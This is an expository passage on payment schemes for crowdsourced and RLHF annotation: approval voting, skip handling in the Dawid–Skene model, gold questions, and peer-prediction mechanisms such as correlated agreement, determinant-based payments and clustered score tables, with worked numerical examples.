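A worker who can't name the right answer may still rule out some wrong ones. Shah, Zhou and Peres (2015), in *Approval Voting and Incentives in Crowdsourcing*, let workers select every option they think could be correct. Suppose one worker hesitates between "cheetah" and "leopard" and another between "cheetah" and "jaguar". If limited to one answer each, they might choose "leopard" and "jaguar", but if they can select both options, "cheetah" is the only one they share, which suggests it is correct.

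No payment rule can always make workers select exactly the options they think could be right. Such a rule would have to lower a worker's expected pay for adding an option they believe has no chance of being right. Since expected pay changes smoothly with the worker's beliefs, the rule would also lower expected pay for adding an option they give a tiny chance, which they are supposed to select.

Shah and colleagues therefore assume that beliefs are coarse, so that a worker gives each option either no chance or a probability above a known value ρ. Their rule starts from the maximum bonus and reduces it by a fraction ρ for each option selected beyond the first on a known-answer question. Workers get no bonus if they leave out the correct option on any of these questions. If beliefs are finer than assumed, workers should add options from the most to the least likely, as long as each one contributes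 more than a fraction ρ of the total probability selected.

In three experiments, each with more than 200 workers, Shah and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed bonus on the same approval-voting interface. The number of options selected and the correctness of the answers differed between the two payments in every experiment (p < 0.01). This is more direct evidence that payment changes behaviour, although the test treats answers from the same worker as independent, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Shah and colleagues left how to combine the selected sets for later work.

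### Skipping and the Dawid–Skene likelihood

The multiplicative rule is useful when an annotator is surer of some questions than of others. In the one-coin model with equally common classes, an annotator is equally sure of every question. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time has a confidence of 0.7 after every signal, and so will answer everything if the threshold is 0.6 and skip everything if it is 0.75. The rule can still select good annotators in this model, but it gives them no reason to answer some questions and skip others.

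If the classes are not equally common, an annotator's confidence can depend on the signal. In the rare-class example, an annotator is 97 per cent sure of class 1 after seeing signal 1, but only 69 per cent sure of it after signal 2. With a threshold of 75 per cent, the annotator reports class 1 in the first case and skips in the second. The buyer then receives only class 1 labels, and all the evidence for class 2 is in the skips.

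The usual ways of handling missing labels ignore that evidence. In Liu and Wang's version of the Dawid–Skene model, the buyer observes each label with a probability that doesn't depend on the label. *Snorkel* (2017), which applies the model to automatic labelling rules, treats how often a rule gives a label separately from how accurate its labels are.

A simple fix is to treat "skip" as another possible report and add a column for it to each confusion matrix. In the rare-class example, the probabilities of "class 1", "class 2" and "skip" are (0.8, 0, 0.2) for items in class 1 and (0.2, 0, 0.8) for items in class 2. A skip multiplies the odds of class 2 by four, just as an honest report of signal 2 would, so the buyer loses no information. The extra column adds K free entries per annotator, so with five classes each annotator has 25 instead of 20. Approval voting would need a column for every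 nonempty set of options, or 31 columns for five classes.

The repair works badly when annotators skip because an item is hard. Suppose they skip only murky photographs, which make up 60 per cent of class 2 and 20 per cent of class 1. One skip should multiply the odds for class 2 by three. Ten skips of the same photograph should also multiply the odds by three, because the buyer still learns only that it is murky. But the model treats the skips as independent and multiplies the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

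Skipping also means that an accuracy estimate covers only the questions an annotator chose to answer. If the threshold were 0.7, the annotator who recognised 95 per cent of clear cat photographs and 55 per cent of murky ones would answer only the clear ones and seem 95 per cent accurate. If the buyer later removed the skip option, the same person would be right on 75 per cent of a batch with equal numbers of clear and murky photographs.

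Shah and Zhou recognise that skipped labels are related to difficulty, and leave a suitable aggregation method as an open problem. They suggest using the pattern of skips to decide which questions to send to an expert. *Multi-object Classification via Crowdsourcing with a Reject Option* (2016) weights workers by their reliability and how they use the skip option, but it assumes that the questions are about equally hard. One of its methods discards workers who answer everything because they may be greedy, although in the one-coin model those would be the most accurate workers.

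### The cost of known answers

Known-answer questions use up part of the labelling budget, and they also cost money to prepare because someone has to establish the answers. In Shah and Zhou's experiments, 3 of the 21 bridge photographs and 8 of the 126 flags were known-answer questions.

Known-answer questions work only if annotators can't pick them out. Someone who recognises them can answer those carefully, guess the rest and still earn the maximum. Giving everyone the same few questions saves money but lets annotators share the answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* warns that too few questions leave the system open to attack, and recommends a few tens to a hundred. Using equal numbers from each class also helps annotators spot them, because an item from a rare class is then more likely than most to be a known-answer question.

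### Known answers for preference data

When two careful people can prefer different responses, the buyer has to decide what counts as a "known answer", and one option is to use the buyer's own preferences. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers (2022) said that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and used 75 per cent agreement with themselves as a soft cut-off when selecting annotators. That suits their stated aim, but paying for such agreement would reward annotators for predicting what the researchers prefer, even when the annotators disagree.

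Checking ordinary preference labels against an expert's takes a lot of work. In the model by Liu and colleagues, an annotator who considers a share η of the comparisons carefully matches the expert's labels with probability (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how clear the comparisons are and how closely the annotator's preferences align with the expert's. If c is 0.2, a fully careful annotator agrees with the expert 60 per cent of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the comparisons agrees 58 per cent of the time. On three of four datasets, Liu and colleagues estimate that even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 checked comparisons per annotator. They observe that a company that could afford so much expert time could have the experts do the labelling.

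One proposal is to show annotators some comparisons twice and check whether their answers match. The probability of a match is (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2, where δ is the chance that even a careful annotator answers at random the second time. If δ is 0.1, the two annotators above give matching answers 95 and 86 per cent of the time, which makes them much easier to tell apart.

This calculation assumes that careless annotators choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer response would pass every check without reading either one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* also found that inconsistent answers are skewed in particular directions. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Paying for consistency could therefore change the conclusions a buyer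 draws from the data, as well as reduce noise.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* uses a reward model, which is trained to predict which response people prefer, to select comparisons on which nearly everyone should agree. On most of the six preference datasets, the model's most confident tenth of predictions matched the recorded preferences more than 90 per cent of the time.

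The paper then tested such questions on 90 annotators from Prolific, an online platform for recruiting study participants. Each annotator judged which response was safer in nine comparisons, two of which were known-answer questions. Annotators who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For half the annotators, the two questions looked like the other seven. For the rest, the two questions included an instruction to select a particular response.

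| Known-answer questions | Accuracy on the other seven, if both right | Accuracy on the other seven, if at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated the two groups by 11 points and the instructed ones by 7, but with 45 annotators in each condition, that 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone was offered the same bonus, so the experiment tests whether the questions identify careful annotators, not whether the bonus makes people more careful. The other seven comparisons also had fairly clear answers, so we can learn little from the results about how annotators handle close comparisons.

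Language models create another problem for these checks. The annotation process in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lets annotators consult search engines and leading language models, under strict guidelines. Comparisons that are easy for a reward model are probably easy for a chatbot too, so an annotator who copied a chatbot's answers would probably pass. The process also treats skips as missing data, discarding comparisons that an annotator can't decide and keeping the clearer ones.

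Even with good questions, the form of the bonus matters. If effort were fixed, the chance that a careful annotator failed a test would fall exponentially with the number of questions. But annotators who know the pass mark can reduce their effort until they are only just likely to pass. Liu and colleagues compare the company's payoff with what it could achieve if it observed effort directly. With n checked items, the shortfall is proportional to 1/√(n log n) for an all-or-nothing bonus and to 1/n when pay rises in proportion to the average score. Going from 100 to 400 items divides the shortfall by about 2.3 with the all-or-nothing bonus and by 4 with proportional pay. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* still favours the all-or-nothing bonus, because a pass mark gives the company clearer control over annotators' effort.

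## Paying annotators by comparison with their peers

A buyer without an answer key can still compare annotators with one another, but the payment must not reward blind agreement. When there are two classes and each annotator labels several items, Dasgupta and Ghosh pay two annotators according to how much more often they agree on the same item than on different items. Two people who always answer "clean" earn nothing, because they agree just as often on different items as on the same one, whereas people who look at the items agree more often on the same one and are paid for that difference.

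### Subtracting blind agreement

In the simplest version, the buyer works out the payment for an item as follows:

1. Choose a peer who labelled the same item, and score 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they don't.
2. Take the annotator's label on a second item and the peer's label on a third, and subtract 1 if these match.
3. Multiply the result by an amount of money large enough to make looking at the items worthwhile.

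Some payments will be negative. The buyer can avoid this by adding 1 to every score, but then annotators who never look at the items also collect the added amount.

In the rare-class example (10 per cent prevalence, 80 per cent accuracy), paying for matches encouraged annotators to report class 1 every time. Two honest annotators match on 68 per cent of shared items. Each reports class 2 on 26 per cent of items, so their labels on different items match 0.74² + 0.26² = 61.5 per cent of the time. Each earns the difference between these two rates, an average of 0.065 points per item. An annotator who always reports class 1 beside an honest peer matches 74 per cent of the time in both comparisons and earns nothing.

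An annotator who sees signal 2 now also scores higher by reporting class 2. Each label counts once towards a match and once towards a deduction. An honest peer reports class 2 on 38 per cent of the items where the annotator sees signal 2, but only 26 per cent of items overall. Reporting class 2 therefore earns about 0.12 points on average, while reporting class 1 loses 0.12.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. The proof allows annotators to differ in skill and to treat items differently, but each must be right more than half the time when they try. They also mustn't be able to tell on which items they will be compared with weaker peers, or they could take less care over those items. Assigning peers at random prevents this.

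Blind reporting by everyone is still an equilibrium, although it earns nothing. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that the buyer can eliminate it by adding a few trusted annotators who always work honestly. This works even if comparisons with them are very rare, but the rarer they are, the more the buyer must pay. Suppose the classes are equally common, everyone who looks is right 90 per cent of the time, and looking costs an annotator the equivalent of one cent per item. If all the others are honest, an honest annotator earns 0.32 points per item, so the buyer must pay more than 3.1 cents per point. If all the others report blindly and only 5 per cent of comparisons are with a trusted annotator, the buyer must pay more than 62.5 cents per point.

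### Correlated agreement

With more than two classes, paying for exact matches can encourage annotators to merge similar labels. If one grader thinks an essay deserves a 1 out of 5, another is more likely than usual to think it deserves a 1 or a 2. The two can match more often if both report 1 whenever they think the grade should be 1 or 2. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments of answers to 104 questions from online courses. Exact matching avoided this problem for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with four or five.

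Their solution, correlated agreement, gives credit for some pairs of different labels. It uses the delta matrix, which compares how often two signals occur together on one item with how often they would occur together by chance:

Δ(s, t) = P(annotator sees s and peer sees t) − P(annotator sees s) × P(peer sees t)

The score table S has a 1 wherever Δ is positive and a 0 everywhere else. The payment for a shared item is then

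S(the two labels on that item) − S(the annotator's label on a second item, the peer's label on a third)

The buyer needs to know only the signs of the delta matrix's entries. With two classes and positively correlated signals, S has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the payment is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

The proof that honesty pays best is short. Suppose the annotator reports F(s) after seeing s, and the peer reports G(t) after seeing t. The expected payment is

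Σ Δ(s, t) S(F(s), G(t))

where the sum runs over all pairs of signals. Every entry of S is 0 or 1, so a joint strategy only determines which entries of Δ to add up. Honesty adds up exactly the positive entries, and no other selection can give a larger total. If an annotator always gives the same label, the sum includes either all or none of each column of Δ. Every column sums to zero, so the payment is zero on average, whatever the peer does. Annotators can't do better by randomising, because that only averages over strategies of this kind.

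Some other strategies, such as reporting "monkey" for every ape, pay as much as honesty when two labels have identical rows in the score table. Shnayder and colleagues found no such pairs of grades in roughly half of the 104 questions.

A buyer who doesn't know the signs can estimate them from the reports. The buyer splits the items into two random halves and scores each half using a table estimated from the other, to stop annotators from influencing the table used to score them. Annotators would gain nothing even if they could choose the table, because any table of zeros and ones only selects entries of Δ. But a small sample may give the wrong signs, so the guarantee becomes approximate. The number of items that Shnayder and colleagues require grows with the cube of the number of classes, so going from two classes to five multiplies it by about 16.

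### What the Dawid–Skene model implies for pay

With two classes, we can calculate the delta matrix from the Dawid–Skene model. Let ρ be the prevalence of class 1, and let v be an annotator's chance of reporting class 1 when the item is in class 2. Let a be the annotator's chance of reporting class 1 when it is true minus the chance when it is false, so the chance when it is true is v + a. For annotators p and q, who err independently given the true label,

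P(both report 1) = ρ(v_p + a_p)(v_q + a_q) + (1 − ρ)v_p v_q

P(p reports 1) × P(q reports 1) = (v_p + ρa_p)(v_q + ρa_q)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves ρ(1 − ρ)a_p a_q, the covariance from the earlier example with flagged images, with a in place of d. The rows and columns of a delta matrix sum to zero, which fixes the other three entries:

Δ = ρ(1 − ρ) a_p a_q × [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

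If both annotators are better than chance, a_p and a_q are positive, so the signs are the same however much their skills differ. One score table therefore works for every such pair. Pairing a careful annotator with a contrarian, whose a is negative, reverses the signs, so both would lose money by reporting honestly.

The expected payment is the sum of the positive entries, 2ρ(1 − ρ)a_p a_q, so it depends on the peer's skill as well as the annotator's. With equally common classes, an annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time expects 0.32 points per item beside an equally good peer, but only 0.08 beside one who is right 60 per cent of the time. (The simplified formula in Dasgupta and Ghosh's paper omits the factor of 2, but the line before it gives 0.32.)

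In the crowd with one careful annotator and two careless ones, the careful one expects 0.08 points per item. A careless one expects 0.08 when compared with the careful annotator and 0.02 when compared with the other careless one, or 0.05 on average. At five cents per point, the careful annotator earns 0.4 cents per item, compared with 1.6 cents for the same work in a careful crowd. If looking at an item costs one cent, it's worth doing only in the careful crowd.

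Pay also shrinks when one class is rare. Two annotators who are each right 80 per cent of the time earn 0.18 points per item if the classes are equally common, but only 0.007 if one class makes up 1 per cent of items. The buyer would have to pay about 25 times as much per point to give them the same incentive to examine each item.

The calculation assumes conditional independence, but annotators can earn more by making the same errors. Suppose two people submit labels from the same chatbot, which uses the two classes equally often. Their labels always match on the same item and match half the time on different items, so each person earns 0.5 points. That is more than the 0.32 points for careful work, even if the chatbot is right only 60 per cent of the time. Shnayder and colleagues describe a similar case, in which students grade essays by length. The scheme Shnayder and colleagues propose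 discourages this only if the intended signal gives a larger sum of positive entries than any other feature the annotators could use.

### When pairs need different score tables

With three or more classes, the signs can differ between pairs of annotators even when everyone is better than chance. Suppose a set of photographs contains equal numbers of monkeys, apes and leopards, and everyone recognises the leopards. Experts can tell monkeys from apes 90 per cent of the time, and novices 60 per cent of the time. The Dawid–Skene model gives the following results. The lenient table counts "monkey" and "ape" as a match.

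| Pair | Δ(monkey, ape) | Honest pay per item, exact matches only | Honest pay per item, lenient table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | −0.051 | 0.547 | 0.444 |
| An expert and a novice | +0.029 | 0.387 | 0.444 |
| Two novices | +0.049 | 0.347 | 0.444 |

If one expert sees a monkey, another expert is less likely than usual to see an ape, but a novice is more likely to. The first expert therefore needs different tables for different peers.

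If the buyer pays every pair for exact matches, two novices can raise their pay from 0.347 to 0.444 by both reporting "monkey" for every monkey or ape. The buyer then loses the little information the novices had about which was which. If the buyer uses the lenient table for everyone, honest reporting pays as much as any other strategy, but experts earn nothing extra for telling monkeys from apes. Shnayder and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the signs are the same for every pair of annotators. A buyer could group similar annotators and use a separate table for each pair of groups.

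### Paying for information

Kong and Schoenebeck's approach doesn't need a score table. As Kong explains, they pay an annotator for the mutual information between that annotator's reports and a peer's, which measures how much one set of reports helps to predict the other. The standard measure is

Σ P(s, t) log(P(s, t) / (P(s)P(t)))

where the probabilities now refer to reports. It compares the same two quantities as the delta matrix, but takes their ratio instead of their difference. Merging labels, adding random errors or ignoring the items can't increase the mutual information, so no such strategy pays more than honesty. Consistently swapping labels leaves it unchanged.

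This argument assumes that the buyer knows the probabilities exactly, which would take infinitely many items. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) explains how it can fail with a small sample. An annotator who sees the same signal on every item will certainly earn zero by reporting honestly, because constant reports can't predict anything. Changing a few labels at random gives some chance of a positive payment. In the rare-class example, an annotator with ten items sees signal 1 on all of them about 5 per cent of the time.

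Kong's scheme uses determinants to avoid the problem. If there are K classes, two annotators label at least 2K items in common, and the buyer divides these items into two groups of at least K. For each group, the buyer makes a K × K table that counts how often each pair of labels occurred. The payment is the product of the two tables' determinants.

The average determinant of a count table is proportional to the determinant of the annotators' joint probability table. The two groups contain different items, so the average payment is proportional to the square of that determinant. An annotator's strategy, written as a matrix F as before, multiplies the determinant by det F. The value of det F lies between −1 and 1, and reaches −1 or 1 only if the annotator reports honestly or consistently swaps the class labels. No strategy therefore earns more on average than honesty, whatever the peer does,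 provided each annotator uses the same strategy on every item.

| Scheme | What the buyer must know | Items needed for an exact guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Dasgupta and Ghosh, two classes | That signals are positively correlated | Two per annotator, three in all |
| Correlated agreement, known signs | The signs of the delta matrix | Two per annotator, three in all |
| Correlated agreement, estimated signs | Nothing | No finite number is enough |
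| Mutual information | Nothing | No finite number is enough |
| Determinants | Nothing | 2K shared by each pair |

These are the numbers needed for the right incentives on average, but individual payments can be extremely noisy. With two classes, the determinant of the joint table is ρ(1 − ρ)a_p a_q, the same quantity as in the delta matrix. If two annotators are each right 90 per cent of the time, the classes are equally common and there are four shared items, each annotator gets nothing 88 per cent of the time, gains a point 11 per cent of the time and loses one 1 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.10 points. Because the average payment depends on the square of the determinant, replacing one annotator's peer with someone who is right 60 per cent of the time reduces it by a factor of 16, compared with a factor of 4 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule.

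The problem gets worse with more classes. With five equally common classes and ten items split into two groups of five, two perfect annotators earn something only if each group contains every class once, which happens in about one batch in 680.

With larger batches, the payments can also show which annotators are more skilled. Kong proves that differences in expected pay are proportional to differences in a measure of quality based on the unknown true labels, if at least three annotators are informative and their errors are conditionally independent. With two classes, this measure is proportional to a². Suppose the classes are equally common, two annotators are right 90 per cent of the time and a third is right 80 per cent of the time. For 95 per cent confidence that one of the better two will earn more than the third, Kong's bound requires about 260 million items. The bound is very cautious,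 and a normal approximation suggests about 100 would be enough.

### Signals that are richer than the labels

All these guarantees assume that an annotator's signal is one of the labels. But a grader usually has a more detailed impression of an essay than "high" or "low". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies annotators who see a number and must turn it into one of two labels.

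In the paper's main example, each grader sees a number equal to an essay's quality plus private noise, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The buyer asks graders to report "high" if this number is above a threshold. Suppose the buyer pays for agreement and sets the threshold at 0.1. A grader who sees 0.11 should report "high", but sees only a 0.48 probability that a peer will, so reporting "low" pays better. As graders near the threshold switch to "low", the effective threshold rises, which gives others a reason to switch too, until everyone reports "low" for every essay.

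Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule prevents this collapse, but graders still gain by departing from the buyer's threshold. Suppose the buyer sets the threshold at 1, so that 24 per cent of essays should be "high". A grader who sees exactly 1 expects a peer to report "high" with probability 0.34. After the deduction for ordinary agreement, reporting "high" earns 0.34 − 0.24 = 0.10 points and reporting "low" loses 0.10. Graders who see slightly less than 1 therefore also gain by reporting "high". If everyone else kept the threshold at 1, a grader's best threshold would be 0.27.

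Frongillo and colleagues show that the threshold drifts to 0 from any finite starting point, so each label ends up on half the essays. Kong's determinant payments have the same stable threshold. The annotators' confusion matrices change as the threshold moves, but the Dawid–Skene model assumes they are fixed.

The problem is smaller when the classes are clearly distinct. Frongillo and colleagues also simulated signals that fall into well-separated clusters. With three clusters, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule had two stable thresholds, one in each gap. The drift is therefore a greater concern for grading essays than for telling cats from aeroplanes in photographs.

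Their remedy is to have graders choose among more labels than the buyer needs. With four ordered labels and a score table that counts neighbouring labels as matches, the example has stable thresholds at about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. The buyer can merge the four labels into two at any of these thresholds, which makes about 70, 50 or 30 per cent of the essays "high". This gives the buyer three choices instead of one, but the choices still depend on how graders perceive the essays. At this level of noise, paying only for exact matches would reduce the four labels to two.

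### Annotators who care about more than expected pay

The guarantees also assume that annotators want to maximize their average score. A worker who gets a bonus for passing a certain score, or a student whose score becomes a letter grade, cares instead about the chance of reaching particular scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a stronger requirement. If the peers are honest, honesty must give an annotator at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy would. Honesty is then the best strategy for anyone who prefers higher scores.

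Correlated agreement doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose two annotators share two items, the two classes are equally common, and the score uses each item once for the match and once for the deduction. If both annotators are honest and right 90 per cent of the time, each has a 34 per cent chance of scoring 1 and a 1.6 per cent chance of scoring −1. Someone who gives both items the same label always scores zero. If the buyer dismisses anyone with a negative score, a cautious annotator may prefer to give both items the same label without looking at them.

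With three classes, blind reporting can earn the top score more often than honest reporting, even with a single comparison. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, an honest annotator gets the top score 23 per cent of the time, while one who always reports the first class gets it 25 per cent of the time. Honest reporting still has the higher average score, but a bonus paid only for top scores would favour blind reporting.

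A lottery solves this problem. The buyer converts the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize, so anyone who wants the prize does best by maximizing their average score. But a single draw for a whole batch adds a lot of noise. For simple agreement on 100 items, it makes the effect of effort ten times smaller relative to the random variation in pay. Holding a separate lottery for each small group of items partly reverses this reduction.

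For two classes, Zhang and colleagues propose a better method called enforced agreement. The buyer decides in advance how many times each label should appear in an annotator's batch. If one label appears too often, the buyer picks the excess at random and changes it to the other label. The buyer then pays for simple agreement. The changes need only affect pay, so the buyer can still aggregate the original labels.

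In the rare-class example, the buyer might require 74 reports of class 1 and 26 of class 2 in a batch of 100. Someone who always reports class 1 has 26 randomly chosen labels changed to class 2 and then matches an honest peer on about 62 items, compared with about 67 for an honest annotator. Zhang and colleagues prove that this scheme meets their stronger requirement whatever numbers the buyer requires, as long as the two annotators' signals are positively correlated.

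They tested the schemes in simulations based on Dawid–Skene models of two real datasets. In the first, 18 people judged whether chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis. The estimated prevalences of the two classes were 61 and 39 per cent, and the rows of the confusion matrix were (0.905, 0.095) and (0.283, 0.717). Correlated agreement would pay honest annotators like these about 0.18 points per item, by the two-class formula. In the second dataset, 110 people sorted 300 tweets into four sentiment classes.

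For the main cost comparison, Zhang and colleagues used the first model to simulate 50 annotators, who each labelled 50 of 500 items. Each annotator's cost of effort rose with the square of the effort. The simulated buyer either paid in proportion to the score or gave a bonus for passing a threshold, set so that about a quarter of scores would qualify. For a given level of effort, the buyer consistently paid least by using enforced agreement with the bonus and basing the required number of each label on how often annotators normally use it. The saving grew as the buyer wanted more effort. The simulated annotators all had the same confusion matrix and responded perfectly to the incentives, so the experiment can't show how real people with different skills would behave.

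Enforced agreement's stronger guarantee does not hold in general when there are more than two classes. On the four-class tweets, the most sensitive scheme that kept the guarantee paid more for matches on rarer labels and used separate lotteries. None of these schemes guarantees honesty when pay depends on rank, because a strategy that lowers an annotator's scores may still raise their chance of beating the others.

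Fixing the number of each label might also stop the drift that Frongillo and colleagues describe, though neither paper tests this. If exactly 24 per cent of a grader's labels must be "high", the grader matches peers most often by giving that label to the essays that seem best, wherever the peers set their thresholds. But graders would then have a reason to call 24 per cent of their own batch "high" however good or bad the batch was.

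## A payment scheme for annotators with different confusion matrices

When annotators differ in skill, correlated agreement may need a different score table for each pair of annotators, and a large crowd has too many pairs for the buyer to estimate every table. Agarwal and colleagues proposed a solution in 2017 and expanded it in 2020. Their scheme groups annotators with similar confusion matrices into clusters and uses one score table for each pair of clusters. One of its two methods for estimating the tables uses the Dawid–Skene model, a connection they believed was new.

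### Why a table for every pair costs too much

The score table for two annotators depends on the signs of their delta matrix. To estimate those signs directly, the buyer needs items that both annotators have labelled. Suppose there are 100 annotators, each item gets five labels, and the buyer wants every pair to share 100 items. There are 4,950 pairs and each item covers ten of them, so the buyer needs 49,500 items and 247,500 labels, or 2,475 labels from each annotator. The total grows with the square of the number of annotators, so 1,000 annotators would require about 25 million labels.

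With five clusters, the buyer needs only 15 tables, however many annotators there are. Five tables are for peers from the same cluster and ten are for peers from different clusters.

How much data clustering saves depends on how the buyer assigns items to annotators. If all 100 annotators label the same 100 items, every pair shares all of them, and the 10,000 labels are enough to estimate every pair's table directly. Clustering helps most when the buyer has many items and can afford only a few labels on each, which is more common.

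### From items to payments

The scheme has five steps:

1. Assign the items. The buyer sets aside some items for clustering and others for estimating the score tables. Either everyone labels the same items, or the buyer spreads them out. In the second case, two randomly chosen reference annotators label all the clustering items, and everyone else labels a random selection.
2. Cluster the annotators, taking them one at a time. To compare a newcomer with a member of an existing cluster, the buyer estimates each one's delta matrix with the same third person, such as a reference annotator. If the two matrices are close enough, the newcomer joins that cluster. A newcomer who matches no cluster starts a new one.
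3. Estimate each cluster's average confusion matrix. For each remaining item, the buyer picks one label at random from each cluster and treats the cluster as a single annotator. Tensor decomposition, applied to three clusters at a time, then gives the matrices.
4. Compute a delta matrix for each pair of clusters.
5. Make a score table from the signs of each delta matrix, and pay each annotator by Shnayder and colleagues' rule, using a randomly chosen peer and the table for their two clusters.

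For clusters a and b, the delta matrix in step 4 is

Δ(s, t) = Σₖ ρₖ Cᵃ(k, s) Cᵇ(k, t) − [Σₖ ρₖ Cᵃ(k, s)] × [Σₖ ρₖ Cᵇ(k, t)]

where Cᵃ and Cᵇ are the average confusion matrices.

The buyer can do all this only after collecting the labels. For an online course, Agarwal and colleagues suggest collecting a semester of peer grades and scoring the graders afterwards. The scheme might then give credit when an "extremal" grader, who uses only A and E, gives an A to an essay that an accurate grader gave a B, or when a contrarian gives the same essay an E.

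In the earlier example with monkeys, apes and leopards, the scheme would put experts and novices in separate clusters. The buyer would pay two experts only when their labels match exactly, but would use the lenient table, which counts "monkey" and "ape" as a match, for any pair that includes a novice. Experts therefore have a reason to tell monkeys from apes, because their peer may be another expert. Novices are always paid by the lenient table, so they could call every ape a monkey and earn just as much.

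The accuracy of the third person in step 2 affects how many shared items the buyer needs. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the buyer wants to distinguish an annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time from one who is right 60 per cent of the time. The entries of the two delta matrices differ by a total of 0.48 if the third person is also right 90 per cent of the time, but by only 0.12 if the third person is right 60 per cent of the time. The number of shared items needed grows with the inverse square of this difference, so the less accurate third person requires 16 times as many.

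### How much an annotator can gain by lying

The guarantee depends on two errors. Both measure the difference between two delta matrices as the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. The clustering error, e₁, is the largest difference between the delta matrix for a pair of annotators and the average delta matrix for their clusters. The learning error, e₂, is the largest difference between a cluster average and the buyer's estimate of it. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under any joint strategy, an annotator earns at most e₁ + e₂ points per item more than they would if everyone were honest.

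The proof begins with ideal score tables, made from each pair's true delta matrix. With these tables, two honest annotators earn the sum of the matrix's positive entries, as in the proof for correlated agreement. No strategy can earn more than this sum under any table of zeros and ones.

If the buyer uses the cluster tables instead, honest pay falls below the ceiling by at most e₁ + e₂. The two kinds of table differ only where the estimated entry has the wrong sign. Suppose the pair's true entry is 0.03 and the estimate is −0.02. The cluster table leaves out this entry, so honest annotators lose 0.03, which is less than the distance of 0.05 between the two numbers. The loss can never exceed this distance, because numbers with opposite signs lie on opposite sides of zero. The total loss over all entries is therefore at most the total distance between the two matrices, which is at most e₁ +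 e₂.

Honest pay is thus within e₁ + e₂ of an upper limit on anyone's pay. Since this limit applies to every table, annotators also can't gain more than e₁ + e₂ by misreporting to influence the clustering or the tables, or by imitating another cluster to get a table that pays more.

The proof assumes that each annotator considers everyone else equally likely to be their peer. If annotators could work out from their items whom the buyer would compare them with, they could coordinate with those people. Agarwal and colleagues suggest removing names from homework before students grade it, so that students can't easily find out who else is grading the same assignments.

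An uninformed strategy still earns zero on average, whatever the score table. Honest reporting is certain to earn more if an annotator's honest pay under the ideal tables, averaged over possible peers, exceeds e₁ + e₂. Agarwal and colleagues' 2017 version of the theorem required this pay to exceed only e₁, but the argument works only if both errors are included.

The condition is hard to meet for weak annotators. With two equally common classes, someone who is right 60 per cent of the time earns 0.06 points per item when their peers are right 80 per cent of the time. The two errors must add up to less than 0.06 to guarantee that this person earns more by looking at the items than by ignoring them. The theorem requires the condition to hold for every annotator, so a single spammer is enough to break that requirement. But the proof treats annotators one at a time, so the guarantee still holds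 for the others.

### Four annotators in two clusters

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the clustering error with four annotators, p, q, r and s, and two labels. Each pair's delta matrix has the number below on the diagonal and the negative of that number off it.

| | q | r | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| q | | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| r | | | 0.15 |

The natural clusters are {p, q} and {r, s}. The average diagonal entry is 0.15 within each cluster and −0.10 between them. For p and r, each of the four entries differs from the average by 0.05, so the clustering error is 0.2.

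The theorem therefore allows an annotator to gain up to 0.2 points per item by lying, even if the buyer knows the cluster averages exactly. An honest annotator earns twice the size of the diagonal entry with each peer. Annotator p earns 0.3 with q, 0.3 with r and 0.1 with s, an average of 0.233, and the other three have the same average. The bound of 0.2 is 86 per cent of this honest pay.

The real gain is zero, because the payments depend only on the signs of the entries, and every cluster average has the same sign as the entries it replaces. The buyer ends up with the same tables as if they had estimated all six pairs separately. The clustering error measures how far apart the numbers are, which does not affect the payments when the signs match.

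No Dawid–Skene model with two classes could produce this example. In such a model, each diagonal entry is ρ(1 − ρ) times one factor for each annotator in the pair. The product of the entries for p–q and r–s would then equal the product for p–s and q–r, but here the products are 0.0225 and 0.0025. The payment guarantee still holds because it doesn't assume conditional independence, which is needed only for the method of estimating the tables in step 3.

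### How much data the scheme needs

A buyer who doesn't want to assume the Dawid–Skene model can choose one representative from each cluster, have the representatives label some of the same items, and count how often each pair of labels occurs. The table below compares the total number of labels the two methods need, ignoring constants and logarithms. There are J annotators, K classes and G clusters. M₁ and M₂ are the numbers of items in the pools for clustering and for estimating the tables. The target error for the estimates is e, and γ measures how clearly the clusters differ.

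| Assignment | Clustering | Score tables, no model | Score tables, Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone labels the same items | JK²/γ² | GK²/e² | JK⁷/e² |
| Items spread at random | JK²/γ² + M₁ | GM₂^(7/8)K/e | GK⁷/e² |

If the number of clusters is fixed, none of these totals grows with the square of the number of annotators. But the number of items the Dawid–Skene method requires grows with the seventh power of the number of classes, K. For a target error e of 0.1, K⁷/e² is 12,800 items with two classes and 7.8 million with five, about 610 times as many. The corresponding figures for shared items without the model are 400 and 2,500.

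The constants make the Dawid–Skene requirement much larger still, and the proof also divides by the eleventh power of a number that measures how well the clusters tell the classes apart. Even for two equally common classes and clusters that are always right, the formula gives more than a quadrillion items. In practice, the tensor method works with far less data, such as the 1,000 items in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues. The formula is therefore more useful for seeing how the requirement grows than for planning a budget.

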